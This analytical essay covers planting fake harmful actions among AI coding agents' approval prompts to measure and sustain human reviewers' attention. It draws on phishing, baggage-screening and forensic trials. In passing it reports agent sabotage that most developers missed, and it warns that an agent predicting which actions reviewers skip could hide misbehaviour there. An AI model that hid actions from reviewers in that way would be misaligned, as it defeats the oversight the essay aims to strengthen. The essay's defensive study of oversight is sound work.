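Employers have been planting tests in office work for years. In a simulated phishing campaign, staff receive fake versions of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and those who click the link usually see a page of advice. Email resembles approval prompts in that it arrives during other work, nearly all of it is harmless, and people want to get through it quickly.

Email attacks, too, seem easier to miss when they are rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Sawyer and Hancock warn that the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky.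 At the lowest rate each of them met just three attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The field trials are much larger, but they instead test the page that people see after clicking. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. A randomly chosen fifth saw only an error message if they clicked. The others saw one of four training pages, which were either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email.

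Employees in the training groups had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjustment for the type of email and other differences, their estimated odds of clicking were about 10 percent lower (odds ratio 0.905, 95 percent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

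Few people read the advice. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the page in only 24 percent of visits. Those who completed an interactive page had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one without finishing. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, and Ho and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the interactive content taught people something. However, finishing an interactive page required answering every question, so the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

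An earlier trial found that a training page could do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half were sent to a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, against 2,155 in the other half, or about 4.6 percent of emails against 3.7 percent. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and some may have thought the company had caught a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so false reassurance is a tentative explanation, but planted weapons can have a similar effect on baggage screeners.

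In the same trial, a short warning above the email cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998. However, the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so employees could have learned that a warning meant a fake. Employees reported suspicious emails at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. Those who heard back when they had correctly reported phishing went on to report more, but the researchers' comparison probably exaggerates the difference. They counted people who had only ever reported harmless emails as having had no positive feedback, whichever group they were in.

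### Telling people that they failed

A smaller trial comes closer to testing feedback. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over about six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered a password saw a training page immediately. Some got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Others got both, and a control group was not told it had failed. The table covers people who had already failed once.

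| After the first failure | Failed at least once more |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.5% |
| Training page | 21.9% |
| Warning email, copied to the manager | 15.5% |
| Both | 14.0% |

The warning email contained no advice on spotting phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people of the threat, not from the content of the training. But the email also told employees they had missed a phishing email, threatened them with a chore and let their manager know. The officers' visits at Fort Bliss combined similar elements. A promise of chocolate for correct reports brought no measurable benefit.

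Some people repeatedly fail simulated phishing tests, whatever happens after they click. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Someone who had clicked on one simulated email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for someone who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the education page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

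That effect largely disappeared when the page explained how emails exploit emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious messages. The effect grew slightly when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. Everyone who clicked saw some page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking without consequences. The results still suggest that badly designed feedback can be worse than none.

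### Why the phishing trials leave the question open

Every group in the three randomised trials, including the control groups, received planted emails. The trials therefore compare what happens after a failure, and cannot show whether planting made anyone more careful. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists a study in which click rates fell over repeated campaigns, but easier emails or colleagues warning each other could also cause such a fall.

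Employees also got very little feedback. The four training groups in San Diego clicked on 15,332 emails in eight months, so the average employee saw about one training page and completed about a quarter of one. Wilkinson's listeners and the European baggage screeners got feedback far more often.

People who ignored a fake email usually got no feedback, although many of them may not have noticed that it was suspicious. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 50,000 Walmart employees who received simulated phishing emails, and found that 7 percent clicked and 17 percent reported the email. About three-quarters did neither, and their employer cannot know whether they recognised it or never got to it. An approval prompt requires an answer, so a reviewer would always either catch or miss a planted action, and could get feedback in both cases.

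In San Diego, the fake emails came about a month apart. A trial with monthly tests will not detect an increase in alertness that fades soon after someone fails a test. In baggage screening, bursts of frequent targets seem to cause this kind of brief increase.

The trials are therefore good evidence against the cheapest kind of programme, which plants one item a month and gives a page of advice to those who fail. No group received frequent planted items with immediate feedback, so the trials are weak evidence about that approach.

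### What users approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. That August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one action in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

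Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people will read and push back when a decision seems worth their attention, although a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste than a single command does.

Many users have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have partly replaced answering prompts with watching the agent work, which is closer to a radar operator's job.

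Anthropic has also run what amounts to a planted-signal test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect because only the displayed text had changed.

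Overall, 13.6 percent of the testers refused the dangerous command. About 17 percent refused it early in a session, but only about 5 percent refused it after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the best available sign that detection declines in agent review, and the proportional drop is much larger than the average in Teichner's 37 studies. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the testers who clicked through prompts fastest were also the most likely to reach 50, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

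Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers. If they refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users refuse all prompts, which is 3 percent of the time, d' would be only 0.78 and c would be 1.49. Those values would describe people who can barely tell harmful commands from harmless ones and are very reluctant to refuse. But the watcher from the earlier examples, with a hit rate of 85 percent, would catch 14 percent with no loss of ability if they read one prompt in six and approved the rest unread. Training helps the first kind of reviewer, while the second needs something that makes them read the prompt.

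The study had no group that got feedback or saw several planted commands, so it measures detection but doesn't show how to improve it. The testers were also not risking their own projects, which may have made them more careless than real users. Anthropic published the results to justify auto mode, in which a language model checks each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or 5 percent, and 15 percent of those it blocked. The testers and auto mode thus tended to miss the same commands, and requiring both to approve would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

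Developers do not seem to do better on longer tasks. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers spent about five hours on a coding task with an AI agent, and 94 percent of them failed to detect its sabotage.

### A browser game

In a browser game that Wauters published in 2026, players review a coding agent's commands, allowing or refusing them under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats.

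Players missed some kinds of dangerous commands more often than others. They let through 12 percent of obviously destructive commands but 35 percent of commands that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of stored passwords. The command they missed most was "npm run analyze", which 65 percent approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server. The miss rate was 52.5 percent for the three commands of this kind, where the evidence was on the screen but outside the command itself, compared with 28.4 percent for other attacks that sent out data or ran hostile code.

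Players also refused many harmless commands. About 45 percent refused to let the agent delete a folder of files that it could easily rebuild. Only 21 percent caught every threat while refusing no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. Refusing more readily would not have helped most of the others much, since they were already blocking legitimate work. They needed more knowledge of the commands or more context.

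Three features of the game should make people more willing to refuse a command than they would be at work: about 34 percent of the commands were threats, players knew it was a test, and the screen froze for a few seconds after a mistake, which gave them immediate feedback. The time pressure may have made players more careless, though developers in a hurry face something similar. Misses fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end of a run, but a run averaged only about ten commands, and the rise may just reflect players running out of time.

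Players caught about two-thirds of threats, while Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven. The prevalence effect predicts a difference in this direction, because threats were common in the game and each tester faced only one. But the commands, the people and the instructions also differed, so we can't tell from this gap how much rarity matters.

### When more review means less safety

If reviewers tire, asking them about everything may protect less than asking them about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard, a program that scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer catches every harmful action among the first C they review. After that, the chance r of catching a harmful action on the nth review is

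r = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)]

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity C of 25 catches 60 percent of harmful actions at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th on. Turan applied it to 125 agent actions and varied the share that the guard sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
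|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A rough calculation shows why, assuming that harmful actions are evenly spread and capacity is 25. A reviewer who gets all 125 actions misses about 52 percent of the harmful ones, while one who gets 80 misses about 36 percent. That improvement more than makes up for the harmful actions that the guard lets through on its own.

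The result depends on the order in which actions arrive. The reviewer in Turan's model always has at least a 20 percent chance of catching a harmful action, so reviewing low-risk actions after all the risky ones could only help. Harmless prompts that come first use up attention the reviewer needs to catch later harmful actions. The model is realistic in this respect, because reviewers can rarely rearrange an agent's work.

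Other features are less realistic. Turan acknowledges assuming the decline rather than measuring it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It also never recovers, while real people can take a break. Turan judged that two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where nearly every action is harmless, the best share to send to reviewers would probably be far lower than 64 percent. The model gives good reason to spare reviewers trivial prompts, but its percentages don't show how many prompts they can handle.

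Turan also examined how far reviewers would agree on what is risky, by having three versions of a language model label the same actions. One was told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic version called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but if they disagree as much, an organisation will sometimes be unable to tell whether a refusal was a hit or a false alarm.

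A guard also changes the share of harmful actions among those a person sees. In the tests Anthropic reported in March, auto mode blocked 83 percent of 52 real harmful actions and 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary ones. If one action in a thousand were harmful, such a guard would flag 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones in every 100,000. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would make about 480 decisions, and 17 percent of those actions would be harmful. But that person would never see the other 17 harmful actions, which the guard had let through.

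If the guard instead stopped everything it flagged and the person reviewed the rest, those 17 would be among about 99,500 harmless actions, or fewer than one in every 5,000 actions. Sawyer and Hancock warned about this situation, and planted actions would raise prevalence far more there than among flagged actions.

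## Designing and testing planted actions for reviewers of AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them. They regard a missed error as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has slipped, and suggest that a miss could lead to a break, a move to other work or retraining. The proposal is a brief entry in a long list of ways to support reviewers. They support it with research on threat image projection at airports, but cite no test on people who review agents.

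Recording which reviewers miss planted actions is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could later use the results in a performance review. The score may also stop being a useful measure of attention once reviewers have a reason to improve it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a reviewer could catch every planted action by refusing every action.

No published trial or deployment seems to have used planted actions to keep reviewers of AI agents alert. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. The researchers' employer, the safety organisation Apollo Research, has planted failures in agents' records to test two companies' monitors. But Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody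 had run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closest, but it did not test a remedy for what reviewers miss. A design for agent review therefore has to borrow from other fields.

### Writing the fakes

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a useful model. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has mixed invented cases into its analysts' ordinary work. A quality division runs the programme; it is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to top management. Its staff first studied real submissions to learn the usual packaging, offences and wording. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the seller's label and seal the tubes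 in a standard police kit under an invented name. By 2018 they had submitted 973 fake samples. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, or about 5 percent, though other analysts may have had suspicions and kept quiet.

An organisation that runs agents could likewise have someone other than the reviewers and their managers write the planted actions. The writers would still need to know the systems well. In Houston, the managers of the firearms section make the fake evidence themselves, presumably because few other people could.

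Planted actions are best based on real incidents. In Anthropic's example, an agent tried to delete old branches on a shared server. To imitate this, a writer could take a session in which an agent correctly deletes branches on the user's own machine and change only the location. The planted action would then have the length, style and position of a genuine one. The agent's explanation, the earlier instructions and the files would all have to match it, because a careful reviewer may check any of them.

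This is much harder when users review their own live sessions, because they know what they asked for and would notice an unrelated action. A language model could write a fake action to suit the session, but nobody could check it before it appeared. Staff who review a queue of other people's agents don't have this knowledge, so an organisation can prepare whole sessions for them in advance, much as airports prepare complete bag images for hold baggage. A first programme should therefore start with these staff.

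Someone also has to check that the planted actions are harmful, since reasonable people disagree about risk. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in experiment designs, uses a method that would work here. A human checker sees a published design beside a copy with a flaw added, and chooses the sounder one without knowing which is which. The checker is then told the flaw and judges it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Writers of planted actions should drop any that checkers judge ambiguous or invalid, but keep some that checkers missed at first and then judged valid. Otherwise, the remaining planted actions will be easier to spot than real harmful ones.

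Software can help check planted actions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) plants hazards to test agents rather than people. Its software checks that the agent can reach the group or record involved, that the planted request suits the task, and that obeying it would break the user's instructions. A planted command to delete a nonexistent file would fail such a check, and a reviewer who approved it would have done no harm.

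The organisation can also show the harmless original of each fake to other reviewers and measure how often they refuse it. This gives a false alarm rate based on items with known answers. Ordinary refusals can't provide this, because a user may have had a good reason to say no. The fakes should cover many kinds of harm, since students who saw one planted target often got no better at finding another.

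### What happens when a planted action appears

Suppose an agent tries to run a project's tests at a moment when the software is set to plant an action. The software holds back the agent's command and instead shows the reviewer one that would send the project's passwords to an outside server. After the reviewer approves or refuses it, the software records the answer, reveals that the command was planted, and shows the agent's command as a new prompt.

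The planted command should exist only as text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that it cannot run whichever button the reviewer presses. The software should record the reviewer's answer only in the results file and not apply it to the real action that is waiting for review. Applying an approval would run something nobody had read, and applying a refusal would stop harmless work. If the software crashes halfway, the real action should stay blocked.

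Reviewers may also do more than press a button. Some will paste a strange command into another window to see what it does, so planted commands should name only files and addresses that the organisation controls and can do without. Others will shut the agent down, cancel passwords or call the security team, so someone on duty in that team needs to know which actions are planted.

The laboratory in Houston takes similar precautions. Its fake fingerprint cases involve only property and non-violent crimes, because its examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. This keeps fictitious suspects out of state and national records. The laboratory also compares unknown DNA profiles with an internal list, which keeps fake profiles out of the national DNA database.

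Feedback should appear as soon as the reviewer answers, because planted tones helped Wilkinson's listeners far more when feedback came with them. It should be short, since most employees left the phishing training pages within ten seconds. The feedback could be one line naming the detail that made the action harmful, such as the outside address. When a reviewer refuses a real action, they should see a message that it was not a test, and a second person should investigate the action.

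The agent must never see the planted action or the reviewer's answer to it. If it saw a refusal of something it had not proposed, it might change its plans. The main log should also exclude planted actions, because an auditor or AI monitor could mistake one for an attack.

Training data needs the same care, because developers often train models on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues worry that models trained on tired reviewers' approvals will learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. Training on an approved planted action would be worse, since the model could learn that people want the harmful action. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what reviewers won't inspect could hide its misbehaviour there. A file of missed planted actions would help an agent make that prediction, so agents should have no access to it. Since 2017, the case-management system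 in Houston has let the quality division hide from everyone else which samples are fake.

### How many planted actions a score needs

A reviewer who sees 200 actions a day, 3 percent of them planted, gets six planted actions a day and takes about 17 working days to reach 100. The share of planted actions caught, p, is only an estimate of the reviewer's true hit rate. With n planted actions, a 95 percent interval for the true rate is

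[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The table shows the interval for a reviewer who catches 80 percent.

| Planted actions | Caught | 95 percent interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 3 to 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 17 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 67 |

With less than a week of results, the score can barely distinguish a poor reviewer from an excellent one. A month of results would show whether a reviewer needs help but would still be a poor basis for ranking reviewers.

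A reviewer who sees six planted actions a day and steadily catches 80 percent of them will miss at least one on 74 percent of days, so a single miss is not the clear sign of slipping judgement that Mitchell and colleagues take it for. A rule that waits for two misses in a row would send this reviewer on a break on 16 percent of days. If the reviewer's hit rate dropped to 40 percent, it would do so on 81 percent of days. This rule is good enough for deciding on breaks, because an unneeded break does little harm. Retraining is more disruptive and should depend on a longer record.

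Even that rule is slow. Six planted actions in an eight-hour day come about 80 minutes apart, so a reviewer could be inattentive for more than an hour before missing two. Combining results from many reviewers would help more. Twenty reviewers would receive about 2,000 planted actions in 17 days, or some 250 for each hour of the shift, which would show when detection usually drops and let the organisation schedule breaks accordingly.

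Some reviewers see far too few actions to be scored individually. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week and that staff read about 50 of them. If 3 percent of those 50 were planted, collecting 100 results for the whole team would take 67 weeks.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity, but this would hardly test human reviewers. Even if the monitors flagged every planted flaw, staff who picked flagged records at random would see one flaw in 2,000. Automated filters choose the most worrying records, so the real share may be much higher, but most misses could still occur before any person was involved. The proposed score is a good measure of the whole system. To test its reviewers, a company would have to plant flaws in the records they read.

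### Estimating how many harmful actions get through

Planted actions can also help to estimate how many real harmful actions reviewers miss, by a method that software testers call error seeding. If reviewers catch real and planted actions at the same rate, then

real total = real found × planted / planted found

Suppose an organisation plants 200 harmful actions and reviewers catch 150, or 75 percent. They also find 6 real ones. If they catch real harmful actions at the same rate, there were 8 in all and they missed 2.

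One reviewer with six planted actions a day would take about 33 working days to produce these figures, and they would still be rough. With a hit rate of 75 percent, finding 6 real problems would be reasonably consistent with any total from 6 to 12. Finding none gives an estimate of zero, but reviewers would find none about 6 percent of the time even if there were 2.

A larger error arises if planted actions are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 75 percent of planted actions but only 30 percent of real ones. If they found six real ones, there would have been about 20 in total, and about 14 would have got through. The formula would still give a total of 8, so the organisation would believe it had missed 2.

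Such a gap is quite plausible. In the browser game described by scalex.dev, players missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands but 35 percent of commands that went beyond the task. Suppose an organisation planted only obviously destructive commands, while its agents produced 100 that went beyond the task. At those rates, reviewers would find 65 of the 100, and the formula would give a total of 74, implying 9 misses instead of 35.

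*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem in a more realistic setting. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident, and many of their checks were too general to reveal them. Planted actions modelled on visible failures would be a poor test of how well reviewers catch silent defects.

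People who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which forensic laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that researchers have found many declared tests too easy. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws probably make detection look better than it is.

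An organisation can reduce these errors by making a separate estimate for each kind of harmful action, using fakes that closely resemble it. It should also have someone thoroughly examine a sample of approved actions. If that check finds more harmful actions than the formula predicts, the fakes are too easy to spot.

### What can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted actions. An organisation can test for this by asking people to tell planted actions from real past incidents. If they do much better than chance, the planted actions need to be more realistic. A reviewer should see each planted action only once, and writers should keep adding new ones, since colleagues will talk about the memorable ones.

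It is harder to keep reviewers from dismissing real alarms as tests. If one real action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who gets six planted actions a day will see about 31 of them for every real harmful one. A reviewer who assumes that a harmful action is a test will therefore be right 97 percent of the time. The organisation can make this guess less accurate only by planting fewer actions, but it can ensure that reviewers gain nothing by guessing. Every refusal should require the same steps until the message appears, and approving a planted action should count as a miss even if the reviewer says it was obviously fake.

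The biggest drawback of planted actions may be extra refusals. Suppose planted actions with feedback raise the share of real harmful actions a reviewer catches from 60 to 80 percent, but also raise refusals of harmless actions from 3 to 6 percent. With 194 real actions a day, the reviewer would catch one more harmful action every 26 working days and wrongly refuse about 150 more harmless ones in that time. If each wrong refusal delays someone by ten minutes, that is 25 hours of delay for each extra harmful action caught. The delay is worth it if the action would have destroyed a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a folder that someone could restore in an hour.

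The planted actions themselves take much less time. At a minute each, they would add up to less than three hours over the same 26 days. But people who find the tests annoying may turn approval prompts off if they can, as users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* did to avoid routine prompts. An organisation that plants actions in users' own sessions should remove at least one routine prompt for each test prompt it adds, and should not let users switch off the rest.

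Tests that people regard as traps will cause resentment. Reviewers should know in advance that some actions are planted, and why. Individual results could go only to the reviewer, while managers see group averages and a written rule bars using the results in performance reviews. This would answer much of what Mitchell and colleagues say about surveillance. The averages would also be harder to game if they combined hits with refusals of harmless actions.

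Scores may have less effect if nobody else sees them, though. The officers' visits at Fort Bliss and the warning emails at the Swiss company both worked well, perhaps because someone in authority learned of each failure. An automatic break after repeated misses is a reasonable compromise, because it gives misses some consequence without punishing anyone.

Planted actions also can't remove a reviewer's reasons to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee work they benefit from, but developers who answer their own agents' prompts nearly always benefit from the agents' work.

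### Sending reviewers fewer actions

An organisation could instead give people fewer actions to review. Anthropic describes two ways to do this. A sandbox confines the agent to an area where it can do little damage, and a classifier blocks risky actions and lets the rest run. Turan's simulated reviewer also caught more harmful actions when a guard filtered out the low-risk ones before review.

A rough comparison favours this approach. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. Reviewers who read every prompt as carelessly as Anthropic's testers would catch about 14. The guard in the earlier example would leave them about 480 flagged actions to review, 83 of them harmful. If they caught half of those, they would stop about 41. To match that without a guard, planting would have to triple the reviewers' hit rate, and even the combination that worked best for Wilkinson's listeners only slightly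 more than doubled theirs.

The comparison depends on how well the guard works on an organisation's own actions, and the assumption that people would catch half of what it flags is a guess. But the difference is large enough that the guard should come before planted actions. Once the guard has removed most of the trivial prompts, the organisation can use planted actions to check whether people still examine what reaches them. Planted actions would then be useful mainly for feedback and measurement, because harmful actions are already common among those the guard flags.

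Planted actions could be more useful for people who spot-check actions that a guard has let through. Without such tests, neither these reviewers nor their employer would know whether they could still recognise a harmful action.

### A trial

A trial could randomly assign reviewers to four groups: no planted actions, planted actions without feedback, planted actions with feedback, and scheduled breaks instead of planted actions. Ideally, the reviewers would work through a queue of recorded sessions, because in a live session someone who approved a planted deletion would soon notice that the folder was still there and discover the plant even without feedback.

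Scores on the planted actions can't be the main result, because two of the groups would get no planted actions and another would get feedback on them. Every reviewer should therefore get a separate set of unannounced harmful actions, written by different people and never followed by feedback. Over 20 working days, a reviewer who handles 200 actions a day might see ten of these test actions and, in the groups that get them, 120 planted actions. Adding ten harmless counterparts would make it possible to compare false alarms. All reviewers should know that tests may appear, because otherwise the groups would differ in suspicion as well as in treatment.

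A feedback message also interrupts the work, which could spoil the comparison, so the group without feedback should see a neutral message of the same length, much as Robison's comparison students saw a countdown. Five-minute breaks after every half-hour take more than an hour a day, while six planted actions take about six minutes. The results should therefore include harmful actions caught per hour of paid time as well as the hit rate.

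Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of the test items without any remedy and 80 percent with one. The number of independent items each group needs is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. The constants correspond to a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 82.

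Answers from the same reviewer are not independent, because a careless reviewer tends to miss many items. If each reviewer sees m items and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same reviewer, the number of items needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table shows how many reviewers each group would need.

| Test items per reviewer | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
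| 1 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 18 | 23 | 37 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 31 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 28 |

Results from the European airport's first half-year imply a ρ of about 0.02 for baggage screeners. Reviewers of agents probably differ more from one another, since some read every prompt and others approve almost without looking. A ρ of 0.3 is a safer assumption, and it requires 31 reviewers per group with ten items each. Comparing each of the three remedies with no planting also takes three tests, which makes a false positive more likely. Using a stricter threshold to correct for this raises the requirement to 41 reviewers per group, or 164 across the four groups.

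That trial is large but realistic. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to approve or deny an agent's actions, with 20 people in each of four groups. But each person made only 12 decisions, far too few for attention to fade. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) registered its rules for excluding participants in advance, which the proposed trial should also do. Seven of that study's 18 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, so participants met unwanted actions far more often than a reviewer normally would.

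The trial would be too small to detect some plausible benefits. Planting without feedback raised detection by 7 points among Wilkinson's listeners, and detecting a rise from 60 to 67 percent would take about 740 independent items per group. If the trial showed no clear effect of planting without feedback, that would be only weak evidence against a benefit. Showing that a remedy reduces the decline during a shift by 20 points would also take about four times as many items as showing that it raises average detection by 20 points.

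After the 20 days, the organisation could stop the planting and the extra breaks but keep the test items for a few more weeks. If the benefit disappeared, as it did at Fort Bliss once frequent signals became rare again, the organisation would have to keep planting to maintain it, and accept the resulting refusals and lost time permanently.
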